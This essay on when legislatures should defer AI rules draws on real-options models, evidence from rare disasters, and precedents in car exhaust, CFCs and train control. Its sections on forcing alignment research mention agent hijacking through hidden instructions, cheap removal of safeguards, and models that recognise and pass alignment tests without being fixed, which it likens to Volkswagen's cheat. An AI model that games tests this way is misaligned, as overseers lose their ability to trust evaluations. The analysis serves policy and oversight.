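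Suppose a company sells an AI agent that keeps hospital records up to date. If every hospital in the country used it, it would save $100 million a year in clerical work. But there is a 30% chance that it has a fault that deletes allergies from some patients' records, which would do $400 million of harm a year. With no further information, using it everywhere has an expected loss of $20 million a year (0.3 × 400 − 100), so the hospitals should refuse it.

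Now suppose the regulator can decide again after a year. Under learning by time, laboratory tests have a 50% chance of finding the fault by then, if there is one, however many hospitals use the agent. Under learning by use, the tests cannot find the fault, but running the agent in 10% of hospitals is certain to reveal it. The table gives the expected net benefit over two years, in millions of dollars and without discounting.

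| Hospitals using the agent in the first year | Learning by time, can switch back | Learning by time, can't switch back | Learning by use, can switch back | Learning by use, can't switch back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 23 | 18.5 | 68 | 59 |
| All | 5 | −40 | 50 | −40 |

If people will learn what they need to know about the agent just by waiting, hospitals should hold off using it for a year, and a rule requiring that is worth having now. If they can learn it only from use, keeping the agent out of all hospitals gains nothing, because the regulator will know no more in a year than today. Releasing the agent everywhere is better than keeping it out only when the hospitals learn from using it and can also switch back. A regulator who doesn't know which kind of learning applies could reasonably choose the trial, which is the best option or fairly close to it in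 every column.

Whether a trial is worth running depends heavily on how much it reveals. In Gans's model, a trial in 10% of hospitals would have only a 10% chance of exposing the fault. If nothing went wrong, the chance of a fault would fall from 30% to 27.8%, still above the 25% at which the agent breaks even. The hospitals would still not adopt the agent, and the $2 million spent on the trial would be wasted. Before deferring a rule for a trial, a legislature should ask the company what result would change its plans and how likely the trial is to produce it.

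### Speed limits

In practice, people learn about a technology both as time passes and as they use it, and a company usually knows more than its regulator. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and assumes that nobody can undo the technology's spread. It finds that when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how strongly it is tempted to take risks, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology can spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. For the hospital agent, the cap might be 10% of hospitals in the first year and, depending on what happens that year, 30% in the second.

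The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and sets the cap there. An eager company will expand up to the cap, which is what the regulator would have chosen. A company may also go slower, perhaps because it has privately seen something worrying. In the model, the company always tolerates more risk than society does, so when even the company prefers to hold back, society benefits too. Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. If the legislature instead made a fixed promise, such as "no rules for three years", bad news in the first year would make it want to break that promise.

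Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the argument to an expected fix. They assume that the danger disappears at some rate as researchers find ways to reduce it, and that reducing it is harder, or at least no easier, once the technology has spread widely. A cap still gives the best guarantee, and waiting brings time for the fix as well as information. But waiting here means delaying the technology's expansion. If companies rapidly put payment agents in charge of half the country's invoices while the legislature defers its rule, the expected fix may become harder to apply. The paper does not settle how tight a cap on AI should be, who should set it, or how to enforce it.

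### What a year without a disaster proves

When a deferral comes up for renewal, its supporters will often point out that nothing terrible has happened. That is evidence in their favour, but its strength depends on how likely a disaster was in that time. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) gives the chance of not seeing a one-off event within t years as e^(−λt), where λ is the event's yearly rate. Even if the rate of disaster were 1% a year, there would be a 99% chance of getting through a year without one.

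Researchers can run into this problem even in experiments they control. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes tests of how AI models behave when one of their tools fails at random. No tool failed in 90 sets of trials with failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. With 50 trials in each set, about 88 of the 90 should have had no failures, so researchers could learn almost nothing about the models from these results.

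Suppose a legislator considering the data centre law thinks two views of weight theft are equally likely. The yearly chance of a disaster is 1% on one view and 0.01% on the other. After a year without a disaster, the probability of the more worrying view falls from 50% to 49.8%, and after ten such years it is still 47.5%. When the fix was four years away, the law was worth adopting if the yearly chance of a disaster was above 0.076%. The legislator's average estimate of that chance would take about 265 years without a disaster to fall below that figure.

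With so little data, the starting assumptions largely determine the conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that analysts who judge self-driving cars from a record with no failures can fall into "dangerously unsound reasoning" if they add assumptions they can't support. Two legislators who disagreed about AI before a two-year deferral will probably disagree almost as much afterwards, and each can truthfully say that events have not refuted their view.

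Experience is much more informative about small, frequent harms. If the hospital agent makes a million updates and staff who check them all find no deleted allergies, the error rate is probably below three in a million. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) lists among the tools for unobserved events. The rule assumes that each update is a separate test, so a million safe updates are very little evidence that an attacker won't later find a flaw shared by every copy of the agent. The record also applies only to the version that produced it, so the evidence for a more capable model is much weaker at first.

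A period without disasters can even increase the danger. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a developer who becomes slightly more confident with each stage that passes without a disaster. The developer is always just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A tax on further development may not prevent this, and worst-case losses have no upper limit. A hard cap does prevent it, provided the regulator moves the cap only in response to what it has learned itself.

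Delaying rules in order to learn more is hardest to justify when a harm is both rare and irreversible. People learn about such a harm from use mainly when it happens, which is too late to prevent it. Laboratory tests can help, if the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Near misses can help even more. Suppose that one in every 1,000 serious attempts to steal a model's weights leads to a disaster. A 1% yearly chance of disaster would then imply about ten serious attempts a year, and a 0.01% chance about one every ten years. Counting attempts for a single year would give strong evidence about which estimate is right, while ten years without a disaster would give very little.

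That calculation needs a believable figure for how many attempts lead to disaster, and it depends on companies noticing attempts and reporting them. A legislature can't count on companies to do this voluntarily. *Real Option AI* (2025), a model of how companies time their releases, predicts that they will publish less technical information just before a major release that is hard to reverse. If that is right, outsiders will learn least just before such a release, when knowing whether to stop waiting matters most.

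## Checking whether the rule would speed or slow the fix

The adoption test did not account for any effect the rule might have on when the fix arrives. Companies may do more research on a danger once a law makes it expensive for them, but less if the law takes up the time of the people who would do that research. A forecast that would be accurate without the rule may therefore be wrong once the rule is in force.

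### Car exhaust

A technology-forcing rule requires performance that existing technology cannot deliver. The US Congress passed the best-known example in December 1970, after carmakers had made slow progress in reducing exhaust fumes. The year before, the government had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls.

The carmakers' forecasts had already changed once under pressure. *Case Study of the Innovation Process Characterizing the Development of the Three-Way* (Dexter, 1979) describes how this happened in California in 1964. In March the carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices as practical, which allowed it to require controls within a year. Three came from outside firms and were catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into harmless gases. In August the carmakers said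 they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The government could fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that exceeded them (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004, *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was not available.

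Five companies asked for the extra year in 1972, and the EPA refused. It had data on 500 test cars, but only one had met the limits and none had run the full 50,000 miles. The agency made its forecast by adjusting the companies' results for expected changes in fuel, wear and maintenance.

In February 1973 a federal appeals court told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to suspend car emission limits for a year. An EPA official had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was safer than wrongly granting one, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them but could not take back a suspension that companies had relied on. Leventhal (1973), writing for the court in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, rejected this argument. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, and if the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute to help General Motors, Ford would already have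 tooled up to build cleaner cars that drove less well. Leventhal also thought that the government would never shut down an industry that supported about one American job in seven, and that a year's delay would do little environmental harm because the 1974 limits were already fairly strict.

The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, granted the extra year that April but set interim limits about half as high as those for 1974 (U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). In California, which had a tenth of the market, he set the limits low enough that almost every car would need a converter, so that manufacturers could learn to make converters on a small scale before they had to make ten million a year. Carmakers had warned of production stoppages if every car needed one at once. Ruckelshaus took this warning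 seriously because two firms that made converters or their parts agreed, even though they would lose sales from a delay.

About 85% of the 1975 models had converters. Time reported that the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" by the interim limits, but the company fitted converters to all its cars that year. Dexter puts the share at 75% for Chrysler and 70% for Ford, but Chen and colleagues write that Chrysler did not use converters until 1977.

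The original limits took much longer to come into force:

| Pollutant (grams per mile) | 1974 limit | Original limit | Interim limit for 1975 | Year the original limit applied nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 3.0 | 0.41, due in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 3.4, due in 1975 | 15 | 1981, with exceptions |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.1 | 0.4, due in 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

Some foreign companies could meet the limits earlier. In December 1972 the EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. In June 1976 California announced that a Volvo with a new three-way converter, which also removed nitrogen oxides, had met all three original limits and used less fuel than other Volvos. A General Motors vice president had called such converters "a theoretical possibility" the year before. But the Volvo had a small engine and expensive fuel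 injection, so its success did not prove that every American car could have met the limits by then.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, sprays and solvents. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont (1986), the largest producer, said that by 1980 its research had identified alternatives for some uses but not all.

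Manufacturers then stopped most of this work. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and that by about 1981 there was little sign of regulation that would make anyone buy them. Someone who looked only at the research under way in 1985 would have forecast a very long wait for substitutes.

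In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC production and consumption to fall by half by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Substitutes were ready for only some uses of CFCs, although people often say the protocol succeeded because they were already available. Sprays could use a pump instead. Two of the chemical substitutes were also in production, but Dugoua describes one as too toxic for many uses and the other as unsuitable for existing refrigeration equipment. Chemists had known about similar compounds for decades but had not learned how to make most of them cheaply, whether they were safe, or how to redesign machines around them.

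In March 1988 DuPont and a competitor expected safety tests of their leading CFC replacements to take at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont introduced its first refrigerants of the new type in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. The UN Environment Programme's *Synthesis Report* (1989) had already concluded that the world could cut the CFCs covered by the protocol by at least 95% by 2000. Britain halved its CFC consumption between 1986 and 1989, almost ten years early, according to Hansard (1990). Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in amendments of 1990 and 1992.

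Recycling and simple alternatives account for much of the early fall, so Dugoua examined research separately. The study counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible CFC substitutes, and compared them with those on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The protocol raised the number of patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases, of 135% and 180%. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they would probably have filed many patents as soon as governments signed, but the number rose gradually.

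This is better evidence than the car case because it includes a comparison group. However, patents are only a rough measure of progress, and public pressure could also explain the growth in research, since scientists linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs in 1988, just as the research was growing. Dugoua found a similar rise for substitutes that did not go into consumer products, which makes that explanation less likely.

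*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont also stood to gain from international regulation, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and regulation offered the company a market for more profitable chemicals. But many of the replacements are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce one large group of them.

### Train control

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American rail accidents, first recommended automatic train control in 1970, after a head-on collision in Connecticut. Over the next four decades, railways installed such systems on only a few routes.

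In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

The basic technology existed, but railways had to make their systems work with one another, obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. As the deadline approached, many were not ready and warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals rather than break the law. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. The railways finished the work in December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of route.

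The safety board found that the system would have prevented several fatal derailments. Derailments killed four people in New York in 2013 and eight in Philadelphia in 2015, before the original deadline. Three more people died during the extension, in December 2017, when a train south of Tacoma, Washington, took a curve at more than twice the speed limit.

The delay harmed people, but this does not prove that the mandate was a good use of money. A rule can get a technology installed and still cost more than it is worth. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth.

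### What made forcing work

A measurable target helped in all three cases. Anyone with the right equipment could test a car's exhaust, so carmakers could not settle the question by saying clean cars were impossible. In 1972 the converter maker Engelhard announced that one of its devices had met the 1975 limits after 50,000 miles. Ford objected that Engelhard had used unusually pure fuel and had not followed the official driving cycle, but this was a dispute about a specific test that another company could repeat.

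Competition to supply the fix also mattered. Converter makers had a reason to contradict the American carmakers, and Honda and Volvo hoped to win customers from them. Without such rivals, the existing companies may control most of the evidence. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, notes that a legal settlement had barred American carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969. The EPA therefore had to gather its own information, and its 1972 hearings used data it had demanded from carmakers and converter makers. A legislature that hears a forecast from an AI company should likewise consult firms that would profit from an earlier fix.

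The penalty has to be one that a government would use. Nobody expected Washington to close the car industry or halt the railways, and it extended both deadlines. The interim car limits were more credible because most companies could meet them. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries outside the treaty risked losing trade, a penalty that governments could impose without shutting down their own industries. Carbon capture had targets and suppliers, but emitting carbon dioxide was often free or cheap.

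Other technology-forcing rules have failed, which shows that a demanding law does not guarantee that a fix is achievable. In 1990 California required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales by 1998, but it dropped that deadline in 1996, when batteries were still expensive and gave cars a short range.

### Forcing alignment and security research

Some security problems meet these conditions fairly well. A government can hire attackers to hijack an AI agent through hidden instructions and count how often they succeed. Many firms sell security software, including containment products like Nvidia's. A regulator could block the launch of one unsafe agent without taking every AI service away from the public.

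The rule's target still has to be chosen carefully. Britain's NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, so a rule requiring that no attack succeed might be impossible to meet. A legislature could instead limit what a hijacked agent can do, for example by barring it from paying a new account without human approval. Companies could meet that requirement in different ways and would have a reason to find the cheapest. Protection against the theft of model weights is harder to measure because serious attempts are rare and a company may not notice a successful one. Hired attackers can test the defences, but they may be less capable than a foreign intelligence service.

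For alignment, the main difficulty is setting a measurable target. Models can often recognise alignment tests, so a company could satisfy a behavioural test without having fixed the model. Car regulators faced the same problem. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI developer could get a similar result by accident if it trained a model until it passed the test.

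Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so the firms that would have to obey an alignment rule are also the most likely to invent the fix. Engelhard could fit a catalytic converter to an ordinary car, but an independent alignment researcher usually needs a developer's permission to look inside its best model. Outsiders can study models with published weights, but a method that works on those may fail on more capable ones. A rule requiring developers to give qualified outsiders access to their best models could therefore speed up the research before anyone can write a good alignment standard.

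A legislature could also set a target for the tools that detect misalignment. A regulator could plant hidden faults in copies of a model and require the developer to find most of them without being told what they are. Anthropic's researchers have used a planted fault to test their translation tool, so this is practical on a small scale. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones, and the developer could learn to look only for the kind the regulator uses. A high score would be useful evidence about the tool but would not prove that the model was aligned.

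### How a rule could slow the fix

Safety researchers often understand a model's dangers best, so a company may ask them to handle its compliance work. If they spend a day a week documenting tests they have already run, they lose a fifth of their research time. According to Chen and colleagues, carmakers in the 1970s complained that constantly redirecting engineers towards compliance stifled innovation. But Ford and General Motors also raised their research spending above its usual 3% of revenue in 1973 and 1974 to meet the new rules. AI companies could hire more people too, although experienced alignment researchers may be harder to find than engineers were then.

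A rule can also lead companies to concentrate on a method that is already available. Leventhal noted that Congress had hoped carmakers would study new kinds of engine, but that they worked mainly on converters, which they could add to their existing engines. A later deadline might have encouraged more ambitious research. Still, the law limited emissions without requiring converters, so Honda could sell a different engine. An AI law that required companies to monitor a model's written reasoning would leave less room for alternatives, even if that reasoning became less informative. Legislatures are most likely to prescribe methods where they cannot measure results, so this risk is greater for alignment than for security.

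The burden may also fall on the wrong companies. A careful developer might delay a launch to comply, lose customers to a careless one that risks a fine, and then have less money for safety research. Foreign competitors might face no rule. Last-minute exemptions would make this worse, for the reason Leventhal gave about Ford. But if regulators enforce the rule evenly, it can help the careful developer, which would otherwise pay for safety while its competitors did not. Dugoua makes this point about the Montreal Protocol, which put competing CFC producers under the same limits.

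### Two arrival rates

To include these effects, the adoption test needs one arrival rate without the rule, a₀, and another with it, a₁. The other symbols are the same as in the data centre example. The legislature should adopt the rule if

K + [(1 − e)hL + c] ÷ (r + a₁) < hL ÷ (r + a₀)

The left side is the total cost with the rule, including the harm it fails to prevent, and the right side is the total harm without the rule. If the two arrival rates are equal, this reduces to the earlier test.

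Suppose a danger causes $1.5 billion of expected harm a year, and a rule would halve that harm at a cost of $1 billion a year. There is no sunk cost, the discount rate is 3%, and without the rule the fix should take ten years on average. Without the rule, the expected harm until the fix arrives has a present value of $11.5 billion (1.5 ÷ 0.13). With the rule, the remaining harm and compliance costs total $1.75 billion a year until the fix arrives.

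| Expected wait for the fix with the rule | Total cost with the rule | Total cost without it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $7.6 billion | $11.5 billion | Adopt |
| 10 years | $13.5 billion | $11.5 billion | Do not adopt |
| 20 years | $21.9 billion | $11.5 billion | Do not adopt |

If the rule doesn't change the date of the fix, it fails, because it costs $1 billion a year and prevents only $0.75 billion of harm. The date didn't affect the earlier test when there was no sunk cost, but here the rule's effect on the date can change the result. The rule would break even by shortening the expected wait from ten years to 8.2.

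The ozone evidence gives a rough idea of whether that is plausible. If research on the fix rose by 135%, Dugoua's lower estimate for patents, and the arrival rate rose in proportion, the wait would fall to about 4.3 years. If the arrival rate grew only with the square root of research, the wait would be 6.5 years, which is still short enough. But unlike chemists in 1987, who already knew which compounds to try, alignment researchers have no list of candidate fixes.

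The same calculation shows how much a rule could slow research and still be worthwhile. A rule that cost $0.25 billion a year instead of $1 billion would stop being worthwhile only if it raised the expected wait for the fix above about 17.6 years, a 43% drop in the arrival rate. Losing a fifth of researchers' time would probably not cause that large a drop, but driving the main research group out of business might.

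The data centre law's effect on the fix also depends on how much of its cost companies pay upfront. At a yearly hazard of 0.05%, the law fails if the protective chips are four years away, but passes if it shortens the wait to about 2.4 years or less. Once companies have spent $10 billion on secure buildings, however, the chips can save them only the $1 billion a year in running costs. Companies would have a stronger reason to pay for chip research if the law gave them time to choose between the chips and the buildings before they had to build.

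Legislators will seldom know whether a rule will speed or slow the research. In the $1.5 billion example, someone who thinks the rule will either halve the wait for a fix or double it should support the rule only if the chance of halving it is above 72%. If the worst likely result is no change in the date, a 33% chance of halving the wait is enough. A legislature can make doubling the wait less likely by letting companies choose their own methods, giving them credit for tests they already run, and paying for extra compliance staff at small research groups.

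## Checking that the rule can still be made later

A legislature that delays a rule must still be able to pass it later. In the data centre example, a deferral of up to 3.7 years stopped being worthwhile if the chance of failing to pass the law at the end was more than about 9%. The risk would reach about 9% over that period if lawmakers had a 2.5% chance each year of losing the ability to pass the law. Supporters of a deferral therefore need good reasons to think that lawmakers will still be able to act.

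### Dean Ball's three conditions

Dean Ball gave such reasons in Hyperdimensional in 2024, while opposing California's SB 1047. The bill's supporters said that anyone who waited for clear evidence of danger would act too late. Ball replied that this would be true only if three things happened together:

1. AI models jump from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, meaning damage of roughly $500 million or more.
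2. Nobody controls those models well.
3. Governments stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

The second condition could come about in four ways. A developer might publish the weights of the world's leading model. A company might keep its model private but police it badly. Developers of open models might soon build one as capable as the private models and publish it. Or a hostile group or state might build a dangerous model itself.

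Ball found the sudden jump the most believable of the three, because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size of the target than on the attacker's skill. Poor control seemed unlikely to Ball, since training a leading model cost billions of dollars and companies such as Meta had investors and reputations to protect. Ball also rejected the idea that governments would stay passive. American officials had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and they could seize an AI company's computers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ball also thought that evidence of real danger would lead Congress to pass a better law.

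The argument has two weaknesses that were visible at the time. The risk of a disaster can still be too high even if it requires three conditions. Suppose each condition has a 20% chance of holding in a given year, assuming the others do. The chance that all three hold is then 0.8%. If one such year in ten ended in a $10 trillion disaster, the yearly risk would be 0.08%, just above the level at which the data centre law was worth adopting if a fix was four years away.

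The third condition is also stricter than necessary. Even a very alarmed government can lack the laws, staff or time to do anything useful.

### The test in 2026

Two years later, events tested all three conditions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking, and limits access to it |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
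| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on two newer Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to its models |
| August | The administration completes its framework for reviewing models but does not publish it |
| September | An American developer reports that a Chinese model anyone can download is about as good at building cyberattacks as Mythos Preview |

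The jump was real, though smaller than the one Ball described. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Earlier models could already help hackers, so the danger did not appear all at once.

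Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, which preserved control at first, but not for long. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party report that in September an American developer examined the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The developer may have had a commercial interest in that finding, but NIST, the US government's standards institute, also judged Zhipu's model the most capable at hacking of any with published weights. According to the committees, anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

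So an open developer had caught up in about five months, by one of the routes Ball considered unlikely. Ball had been thinking of Meta and the French company Mistral, and doubted that China's government would want such a dangerous model to exist. But Ball also pointed out that a California law could do little about a foreign state, which still seems right, since SB 1047 would probably not have stopped Zhipu from publishing its model.

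The export specialist Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Mythos had caused a "sea change" in Washington. Trump signed the executive order about eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. Press reports cited in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* said officials had originally planned on 90 days. The order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing.

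Ten days later the government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards, which Anthropic described as a minor problem that other models shared. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

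### Powers made up on the spot

Ball was right that Washington would act, but it used neither a new law nor the Defense Production Act. The government never published its order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often uses this power for chips going to particular buyers in China, but it had never used it so broadly.

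According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, no single body of law squarely supports the directive. A Biden administration rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, giving up a power that the government might have wanted 13 months later. Because Anthropic complied and the controls lasted only 18 days, we can't tell whether a court would have upheld them if they had lasted longer.

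In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis in Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That supports Ball to some extent, because the government gained real influence over releases within about three months of the first warning, without waiting for Congress. But the framework was still unpublished, and Conner lists basic questions that nobody outside the process could answer, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A developer can't prepare for conditions it hasn't seen, and a court would struggle to judge whether officials had applied them fairly.

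In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepted that acting against Mythos "may have been legitimate" but objected to a president deciding alone and in secret, perhaps to reward one company or punish another. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court, and according to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. In a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

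The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. If so, the government could stop a model's release but could not tell the company how to make the model safe enough.

An emergency order of this kind is a poor substitute for a binding safety requirement. It can cut off access to an online service but can't recall published weights. It also takes effect after a company has built the model. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 were not yet available to customers, so a power over public releases would not have prevented those break-ins.

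According to the newsletter techieray, the European Commission responded to Mythos by relying on cybersecurity duties that European law already placed on developers of general-purpose models, and it supported a staged release. Britain's financial authorities issued a joint statement, and Japan set up a task force. The Commission did not have to look for a legal basis after the danger appeared, though this does not prove that European law made anyone safer.

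### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

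Deferring a rule gives people time to learn, which addresses the first half of the dilemma, but it makes the second half worse. The House committees' report on Chinese models is mainly about the second half. In 2012 another House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American phone networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

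The committees think the same thing is now happening with AI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes one of their examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computers in the United States. One assistant built on them handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. The report does not appear to accuse Airbnb of breaking any law, and the company had not paid a Chinese developer.

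*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the warning that removing Chinese open weight models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. That estimate depends heavily on the comparison with Huawei, which may exaggerate the difficulty. A carrier has to send someone up a tower to replace a radio, whereas Airbnb could switch the model it uses for customer service without changing the screen. The committees themselves write that replacing a model can take months of work. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, because a company can adapt and rename one and build it into a product without telling buyers where it came from.

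The report is about dependence on China, and its Republican chairmen want to promote American alternatives. But a legislature would face much the same problem if it wanted to restrict a type of American model for safety reasons. Dependence may already have affected the Fable case. Lawfare noted at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If banks and hospitals come to rely on such models, an 18-day shutdown will do far more damage, and officials will hesitate longer before ordering one.

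### A growing lobby

Political power can entrench a technology even when replacing it would be cheap. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between policymakers, who are learning what rules they need, and an industry that is learning how to stop them. An industry's influence depends on how many people work in it or supply it, how much the public sympathizes with it, how much money it can spend, and whether its supporters live where their votes matter. All of these can grow with the industry. As a warning, Callander cites cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political donors in the 2024 American elections.

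Gans considered technologies that users can abandon and technologies that they can't, and treated the difference as given. For Callander, whether society can turn back depends on how long it waits, because the industry gains political power as it grows. A country that lets everyone use a product to discover its harms may learn about them only after it has lost the ability to respond. Limited trials have the added advantage of creating fewer jobs and customers for a lobby to defend.

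Callander gives no estimate of how fast that ability declines, and the recent record is mixed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a spending bill, although several large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A growing industry can create opponents as well as supporters, especially if people blame it for lost jobs or break-ins.

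Callander suggests giving one agency authority over AI in advance, so that companies can't choose the friendliest regulator. The industry might capture that agency, but Callander thinks Congress could reduce that risk by creating a new one dedicated to AI. Another suggestion is to keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ the most people, which would make it harder for one lobby to have both money and votes. That would be a much larger intervention than most safety rules.

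### Rules aimed at the wrong target

Acting early has a similar problem, because the technology can change before lawmakers finish a rule. In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes how this kept happening to European lawmakers. They first designed the EU AI Act around particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. When general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT became important, lawmakers added duties for them late in the process. Those duties relied partly on a compute threshold, with stricter rules for models trained using more than a set amount of calculation.

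Developers then found that they could improve a model's answers by letting it calculate for longer each time someone used it. The amount of calculation used in initial training became a less reliable guide to a model's abilities, and the EU had to make further adjustments through a code of practice. Leicht thinks that by mid-2025, less than a year after SB 1047 was vetoed, its thresholds would also have been unreliable for identifying the most advanced models.

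A compute threshold is attractive because a company can measure its compute and knows before training whether it will cross the line. But Tech Policy Press points out that companies can stay just under the threshold, that better algorithms get more from the same amount of compute, and that cheap extra training can give a finished model new abilities. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that an old threshold may cover models now known to be harmless while missing smaller ones that have become dangerous. Lawmakers can let an agency update the threshold, but LawAI expects them to leave this power out unless someone pushes for it.

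Changing the law itself may be difficult. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) argues that special interests defend existing rules and legislators defend their reputations. It also cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that innovation fell sharply among makers of medical implants when the companies supplying their plastics faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. A rule can therefore do most of its damage to firms that rulemakers weren't considering.

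Callander's lobby can also make early rules worse. The first companies to succeed can press for standards that suit their own technology, and newcomers then copy that technology because an unfamiliar design might not qualify. Such a standard could keep the safest design off the market if nobody has tried that design yet. Secret rules may have a similar effect. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the companies that have read the White House framework are the big ones, and that the framework largely left out open-source developers.

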